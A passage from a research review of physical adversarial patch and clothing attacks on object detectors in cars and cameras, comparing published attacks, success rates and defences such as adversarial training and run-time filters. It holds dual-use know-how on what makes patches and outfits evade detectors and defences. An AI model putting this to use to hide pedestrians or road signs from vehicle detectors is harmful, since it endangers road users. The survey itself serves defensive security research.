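*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested patches in a desert against detectors designed for aerial and satellite images. The attacks were far more difficult to carry out than in earlier settings, and the researchers concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated".

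### Stickers against production cars

A road-sign system in a production car does more than run a detector on each frame. In a study publicised by UC Irvine (2025), Ningfei Wang and his team tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. The attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but this success didn't carry over to the others. Overall success rates were much lower than the team had expected from earlier research.

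One likely reason is what the team calls spatial memorization. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so a sticker meant to hide a stop sign has to work in every frame from the moment the sign comes into view.

This makes success rates per frame misleading. Eykholt and colleagues' attack succeeded in 84.8% of frames from a moving car, but a car with this kind of memory would still have a record of the sign if it read "stop" correctly in just one of the remaining frames. The team therefore devised new measures of success that take memory into account, and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of the results contradicted claims in the original papers.

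Memory should instead help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. One false detection could persist, so the attacker would need to fool the detector only briefly. A fake stop sign could make a car brake in moving traffic, so low success rates for hiding signs don't make a system with memory safe.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already described tests on a real car, using speed limit signs altered without access to the inside of the car's recognition system. It reports that the signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions. Together, the two studies suggest that production cars are vulnerable to some attacks, and that an attacker has to find out which attack works on which car.

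### Incidents and incentives

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using an adversarial patch or garment maliciously. The known successes against commercial cars are demonstrations by researchers.

Would-be attackers have easier options, which explains the rarity of these attacks better than a lack of skill or money does. Wang told UC Irvine that anyone with a graphics card, a colour printer and some open-source software could make the stickers. But somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bin bag or take it down, which also works on human drivers. Somebody who wants to avoid face recognition can wear a mask.

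The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If an adversarial shirt works, the camera system raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to check the footage. After a crash, investigators could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary detection error.

Still, an operator deciding what to spend money on has to weigh a threat with no known victims against drawbacks that affect every journey. PBCAT slightly lowered a detector's AP50 on clean photos of people, and ASD more than doubled the processing time per image. If a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a day and a more robust detector misses one more in every 10,000, the fleet would miss 100 more people a day, even without any attacks. The operator would need to expect a lot of attacks before accepting that.

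Operators of face recognition have more reason to invest in defences, because a person who fools a passport gate gains something directly, while a person who sabotages a road sign usually gains nothing. A carmaker still has little to lose by using adversarial training if it barely reduces a road-sign detector's accuracy, as the main REAP results suggest. New laws that require security measures in AI products may also lead operators to act before anyone is hurt.

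### Better attacks on pedestrian detectors

The main reply is that a weak published attack doesn't limit what a determined attacker can do. Benchmarks average over thousands of signs, viewpoints and weather conditions, but a real attacker can choose one sign on one road and wait for suitable light. They can also buy the same model of car and keep changing the sticker until it works. Attacks have also improved since many of the patterns in these benchmarks first appeared, particularly attacks that transfer to detectors the attacker has never seen.

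*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* supports both sides. One of the laboratories behind it belongs to the carmaker Changan, so the industry isn't entirely indifferent. The paper first shows that the usual scores exaggerate the danger. If a patch makes the detector draw a box around only a pedestrian's head and chest, and the box overlaps the true one by 40%, the usual rule counts this as a miss, yet a car would still brake. The researchers therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no box touches the person at all.

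By this measure, many older patches barely work on unfamiliar detectors. The researchers tested patches made for the detector YOLOv2 on another detector, YOLOv5. The 2019 patch AdvPatch succeeded on 25.2% of images, and a patch of random noise on 22.1%. The noise scores so high partly because an image counts as a success if even one person in it disappears, which is more likely in a crowd.

Their own patch, P³A, scored 35.7% on YOLOv5. It differs from earlier ones mainly in two ways:

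- The optimisation lowers the product of a box's confidence and its overlap with the person. An attack that lowers only confidence can leave behind a slightly misplaced box that would still make a car brake.
- Half of the time, the method adds a blank border to a training photo to make it 1,920 pixels wide and high. A person 300 pixels tall fills half the height of a 600-pixel photo but less than a sixth of the enlarged one, which is closer to how pedestrians look to a car's camera.

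On seven sets of driving images, the version made for YOLOv2 succeeded 47.7% of the time against other detectors, compared with 35.9% for T-SEA, a strong attack from 2023. Two run-time defences also did poorly on driving images. NAPGuard's average precision in finding the patches fell from 99.5% on ordinary photos of people to between 43% and 58% on four sets of driving images. On one of those sets, the attack's success rate rose from 38.4% to 50.7% after PAD tried to remove the patch.

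In the road test, the car approached the person from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. With the new patch, the longest period in which the detector missed the person was 2.30 seconds, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for three older patches. That period began only when the car was about four metres away. The whole approach took around ten seconds, so the detector must have found the person at least intermittently before then. At 50 km/h, a car four metres away would reach the person in 0.3 seconds, which is too late to brake.

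Two papers published in April 2026 report further progress in attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that target three parts of a detector at once: its confidence scores, the position of its boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes. In digital tests on eight detectors, the patches lowered mean average precision from 100% to below 45% for every combination of training detector and target detector. (The starting point is 100% because the paper counts the detector's output on clean photos as correct.) However, the paper compares its patches with earlier attacks only on the detectors each patch was made for, so it doesn't show that the new patches transfer better.

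In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise one patch against two detectors together, adjusting the weight of each as they go. On MS-COCO, the patch lowered mean average precision to 28.3%, averaged over three detectors, compared with 32.1% for AdvPatch and 54.2% for a plain grey patch. On the only detector not used to optimise the patch, the score was 32.1%, a modest gain over the 37.5% for AdvPatch, a method from 2019.

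Neither paper shows that an attack can hide pedestrians at distances that matter to a fast-moving car. Yan and colleagues measured success with printed patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. Zhu and colleagues describe high success rates in the real world but offer only pictures as evidence. Transferable attacks are clearly improving in digital tests, but it is much less certain how much more dangerous they have become on the street.

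### The shortage of physical tests

Better physical tests would settle much of this disagreement, but they take a lot of work. Lian and colleagues rendered 7,200 images for each attack. Photographing a single pattern that many times, at one photo a minute, would take 120 hours, and the light and weather would keep changing throughout.

Researchers therefore run small tests, which leave wide margins of error. Yan and colleagues made 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle. If an attack works in 10 of 20 independent attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A defence would have to make a very large difference to show up in a test of that size.

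Results from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the tests are digital. Zhu and colleagues found that AdvPatch was stronger than T-SEA on all three of their detectors. In the P³A paper's tests, T-SEA was usually much stronger than AdvPatch. The two papers used different images and made the patches for different detectors, so both results may be right, but a defender can't tell from them which attack to prepare for.

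Simulation is the obvious substitute for physical testing, and a detailed one like REAP is much better than pasting patches onto photos. But a simulation has to be checked against reality, and REAP's check used only 44 pairs of photos. Schack and colleagues' lamp experiment shows how wrong a simulation can be about something as ordinary as coloured light.

Because of this shortage, attack papers can show that a patch works somewhere, but seldom how often it would work on an ordinary street. Developers of defences have the same difficulty, as PBCAT's unscored videos showed. Operators have no reliable figure for how often attacks would succeed without a defence, which they would need to estimate how many attacks it would prevent.

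## What happens when defended systems meet real adversarial objects

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published what seems to be the most thorough physical test of defences so far. Two people wore printed adversarial clothes in front of a camera, and the researchers ran the footage through a detector protected by each of nine defences in turn. One outfit evaded all nine in most frames.

### Larger patches

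The clothes study grew out of a simpler experiment on patch size. Researchers usually test a defence on patches of one standard width, 20% of the diagonal of the box around the person. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the patch in steps to 30% of the diagonal, which gave it 2.25 times the usual area. They kept the resolution of the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels, so a larger patch covered more of the person without giving the attacker more pixels to optimise.

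Feature norm clipping (FNC) shortens unusually long feature vectors inside the network. It was tested because nothing in its design depends on the size of the patch. Against patches of the standard size, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3%. With FNC, average precision stayed above 53% even when the attacker knew about the defence. Against these adaptive patches, average precision fell quickly as the patch grew, and at 1.5 times the standard width FNC no longer helped.

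A likely reason is that FNC sets its limit relative to the average vector length. In the earlier example, a patch produced one vector of length 500 among 48 of length 10, and FNC cut its share of the total length to less than a twentieth. If the patch is large enough to produce four such vectors, the average rises from 20 to 50 and the limit from 22 to 55. After clipping, the patch's vectors still make up about a third of the total length.

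Few people could carry a board that size without attracting attention, but a patterned shirt and trousers cover even more of the body and look fairly normal.

### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues designed the clothes by rendering a 3D figure against 376 background photos and adjusting the colour of every point on the fabric to lower the detector's score. They call this attack Texture3D. A tailor can't place a pattern exactly, and bodies differ, so at each step they shifted the pattern at random by up to a tenth of its width and height.

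The researchers made four outfits. The first targeted an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the second a version with l-infinity adversarial training, and the third a version with FNC. They optimised the fourth against all three detectors at once. Each wearer turned in a circle four metres from the camera, and the researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video.

The defences were adversarial training, FNC, six of the run-time methods described earlier (LGS, Jedi, SAC, NAPGuard, APE and UDF) and IDBD, which looks for areas with both sharp edges and high entropy.

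The table gives the attack success rate for each outfit, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Outfit for the ordinary detector | Outfit for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit for the FNC detector | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| L-infinity training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
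| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames. Frames of the same two people turning round are far from independent, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between 5.47% and 76.56% for the adversarially trained detector is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

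The outfit optimised against all three detectors succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against every defence. The outfit for the ordinary detector was much less effective against some defences. L-infinity training stopped it almost completely, and LGS and IDBD cut its success rate to about a quarter.

SAC and NAPGuard have the same figures as the undefended detector in all four columns, presumably because they didn't recognise the clothes as patches. Some defences helped the attacker. Against the outfit for the adversarially trained detector, Jedi raised the attack's success rate from 67.97% to 83.59% and LGS raised it to 78.91%. Darkening or painting over a suspicious area that covers most of the wearer may also remove what the detector needs to recognise a person.

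Zhang and colleagues also varied the angle and distance for the fourth outfit. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera could see less of the pattern. From the front, the attack's success rate was above 80% against every defence. Averaged over all angles, the rate stayed above 20% at every distance. It generally fell as the wearer moved further away, except against adversarial training and Jedi. The adversarially trained detector is worse at finding small objects, which probably explains why distance didn't help it.

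### Simulated and real results

In the PBCAT paper, Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough to validate a defence. Attacks usually lose some strength when they are printed and viewed in changing light, so a defence that works in simulation should work even better on real objects.

The clothes study doesn't directly contradict this, because no defence passed the simulated test and then failed the physical one. All nine also failed in simulation against the pattern for all three detectors. But simulation poorly predicted which defence would work best on the real clothes. Jedi had the highest simulated AP50 against that pattern, at 17.2%, followed by adversarial training at 11.1%, and no other defence scored above 4%. On the real clothes, Jedi came fifth, with the attack succeeding in 87.50% of frames. Zhang and colleagues think Jedi's simulated score depended on unrealistic rendering.

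The ranking changed even more for the outfit made to attack the ordinary detector. In simulation, FNC (7.6%) and Jedi (5.3%) scored higher than IDBD (1.7%) and LGS (0.9%). On camera, IDBD and LGS stopped the attack in about three quarters of frames, Jedi in about a fifth and FNC in fewer than one in twenty. Different scoring may explain part of this, because the AP50 metric used in simulation counts low-confidence boxes, while the physical test ignored any box with confidence below 0.5.

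Rendering is a plausible cause of the rest. Differentiable renderers have to simplify how light behaves, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. Defences such as Jedi and LGS measure fine detail, so they may respond differently to a shirt rendered this way than to a photo of a real one. For car camouflage, Liu and colleagues use the simplified renderer only for the patterned panels and a realistic one for everything else in the scene.

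The assumption that printing weakens an attack is also not fully reliable. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photos of each. They compared the results with two simulations from the same camera positions. The first stretched the flat pattern to suit the view and pasted it into the image, as many digital tests do. The second, their own method, built a 3D model of the scene from photos and attached the patch to the object's surface. The target was an undefended image classifier, and the table gives the attack success rate.

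| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
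| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

In six of the eight groups, the printed patch worked better than the overlay predicted. The overall averages still support Li and colleagues, with the overlay predicting a slightly stronger attack than the real one, because it was so wrong about close views from the side. There it predicted a success rate of about 60%, but the real patch almost never worked. The 3D reconstruction was much more accurate within three metres, though it overestimated the attack beyond that.

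An attacker who relies on simulation can also choose the wrong design. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide a car from an overhead camera with either a patch on the roof or long strips on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in simulation, lowering the detector's score by up to 85.5%, but the roof patch worked better in the physical test, apparently because it stayed more consistently visible. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation didn't reliably help.

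Zheng and colleagues tested defences independently by printing 30 patches and taking 540 frames with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well in digital tests mostly did well here too. PAD was the clear exception. It was among the best digitally, but several other defences overtook it in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. Digital tests can miss this kind of failure, which is unrelated to the strength of the attack.

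So Li and colleagues are probably right that a defence that fails in simulation isn't worth printing patterns for, but a good digital score still needs checking. Settling the matter would require running defences that do well in simulation, such as PBCAT and ASD, on footage of real adversarial clothes and comparing each frame with a simulated one from the same position. Li and colleagues' argument would fail if the attack often worked on the real frame but not on the simulated one. Yuan and Zhang's matching method could provide most of the procedure, although it doesn't cover fabric that folds.

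Such a test is hard to repeat exactly with live wearers. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a test rig that shows patches on screens to control their position, size and angle, and uses cardboard cut-outs to fix the person's pose. For clothing, a mannequin on a turntable would provide the same control.

### Protection against attacks not used in training

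Adversarial training seems to protect a detector from real adversarial clothing mostly when the attacker designed the clothing for a different detector. The l-infinity-trained detector missed people wearing the outfit made for the ordinary detector in 5.47% of frames, or seven out of 128. When Zhang and colleagues optimised an outfit against the l-infinity-trained detector, it missed the wearers in 76.56% of frames.

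An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can target several at once. The outfit designed to fool all three detectors was about 12 percentage points less effective against the trained detector than the outfit made specially for it, but lost no effectiveness against the ordinary one. Bayer and colleagues found something similar in digital tests, where patches optimised against adversarially trained versions of YOLOv10 transferred better to other detectors than patches made for the original.

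In their 2026 paper on ASD, which combines a filter with adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues tested real clothes with the older patterns AdvTexture and AdvCaT. They used 32 frames from each of six videos per pattern, filmed indoors and outdoors. The clothes targeted an ordinary Faster R-CNN, whose AP50 was 0.2% against AdvTexture and 5.9% against AdvCaT. A Faster R-CNN with l-infinity adversarial training alone scored 99.0% and 100%.

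Models given the same kind of training score far lower when the attacker knows about that training, and their scores also vary with the pattern. The table combines AP50 scores from all three papers for Faster R-CNN with l-infinity training. Higher scores are better for the defender.

| Pattern | What the attacker can change | Made for the ordinary detector | Made for the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
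| AdvTexture | One tile, repeated over the clothes | 99.0% (real clothes) | 30.5% (simulated) |
| AdvCaT | Camouflage shapes in a few set colours | 100% (real clothes) | 39.6% (simulated) |
| Texture3D | The colour of every point | 62.7% (simulated) | 6.0% (simulated) |

The last column shows why l-infinity training looks useful in the PBCAT paper and nearly useless in the clothes study. Both papers used a detector that the same earlier project had trained and published, and it scored about the same without an attack, at 92.5% on ordinary rendered figures in one paper and 93.7% on figures in random patterns in the other. The main difference is that Texture3D can vary its pattern across the body, for example between the chest and the legs, while AdvTexture has to use the same tile everywhere.

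PBCAT wasn't among the nine defences, and its AP50 scores against clothing, 60.2% and 56.4%, came from tests on the two more restricted patterns. Texture3D would probably lower those scores, but there is no good way to estimate by how much. Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT on two kinds of patch made to attack an ordinary detector. Its AP50 was 90.9% and 86.3%, compared with 31.7% and 54.4% without a defence. As with l-infinity training, the protection is strongest against attacks designed for another model.

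AdvCaT may also be an easy test for defences when real people wear it. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that AdvCaT's success rate varied widely as the wearer turned, while the paper's own pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time from most angles. The comparison comes from a rival team, but it is another reason to test defences on newer adversarial clothing patterns.

The decisive experiment would be to optimise one Texture3D outfit against a PBCAT-trained detector and another against the l-infinity-trained detector, then sew and film both. If PBCAT's advantage survived, it would be strong evidence that training on a proxy attack that takes little compute can protect against real adversarial clothing. Neither computing time nor access to the methods prevents this experiment. Texture3D ran for 100 rounds over 376 backgrounds, or about 37,600 image passes if each round used every background once,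 which is fewer than the car camouflage described earlier needed. Wei Zhang, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu co-wrote all three papers, so they have access to the methods.

### Run-time defences and informed attackers

In the clothes study, Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC. The other seven failed against an outfit that was not optimised to evade them, so an attacker who targeted one of them could presumably do at least as well.

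Zheng and colleagues judged some run-time defences more favourably. In their digital tests, an attacker could evade LGS by adding a smoothness penalty, but Jedi held up well, as did Zmask, which suppresses unusually strong signals inside the network. Like Jedi's developers, they argue that removing the features these defences look for also weakens the patch.

The two results can both be right, because Zheng and colleagues tested patches and left clothing to future work. If patches need high entropy because they are small, as Jedi's developers suggested, a pattern covering a whole outfit may need less. Similarly, NAPGuard removed printed patches in Zheng and colleagues' physical examples but made no difference to any outfit in the clothes study.

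Even with patches, locating the pattern accurately isn't enough to protect a detector. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, NAPGuard located patches the most precisely of any defence, but NutNet protected the detector best despite being only average at locating them.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Under one strong patch attack, a YOLOv3 detector had an AP50 of 32.2% without a defence, about 69% with either one, and 87.4% with NutNet. This doesn't mean that NutNet is safer, because the patches don't seem to have targeted the defences, and a certificate is most valuable against an attacker who does.

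Results on real clothes also depend heavily on the garment. In the videos from the ASD paper, LGS had an AP50 of 0.4% against AdvTexture and 98.8% against AdvCaT, although both patterns targeted the same ordinary detector. Jedi scored 80.4% against AdvTexture and 92.9% against AdvCaT, much better than its results against Texture3D would suggest. On an ordinary detector, ASD scored 85.9% against AdvTexture but only 19.0% against AdvCaT. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 100% against both, but adversarial training alone reached at least 99%, so the videos don't show how much ASD adds.

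A filter can also reduce detection accuracy when nobody is attacking. In the clothes study's simulations, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 88.5% on people in clothes with random patterns. SAC lowered it to 48.5%, probably because it misclassified busy clothing as patches.

Recent trials on road signs leave the question of informed attackers open too:

- *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an alarm for cars that run several vision models at once. As a test car approached a printed adversarial stop sign, the object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it, and the disagreement set off the alarm. The pattern targeted only the object detector, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if an attacker printed a sign designed to fool both models.
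- *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a training method instead of a filter. Two printed bars covered about 19% of a speed limit sign, and four classifiers each judged photos taken from four distances. They were right in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and 12 of 16 with the new method. The paper leaves attackers with direct access to the defended classifier to future work.
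- *AdROD* (2026) compares several defences as a car drives towards a stop sign from 20 metres away. The researchers chose an existing patch known to work well when printed. One version of their own defence took effect late in the approach but still came second among the defences that don't depend on knowing the attack. They also tested the system in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, with a car travelling at 20 km/h.

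To test whether run-time defences work on real objects, researchers would need to make a separate outfit for each one, optimised against the filter and detector together. Gradient shortcuts like the one that in 2018 made LGS look stronger than it was would make the test too easy. ASD with adversarial training is the most important defence to test, because it scored 70.1% against AdvTexture in simulation even when the attacker knew about the defence. Researchers should also film the wearers in ordinary patterned clothes, to measure how often each filter makes the detector miss someone who isn't trying to hide.
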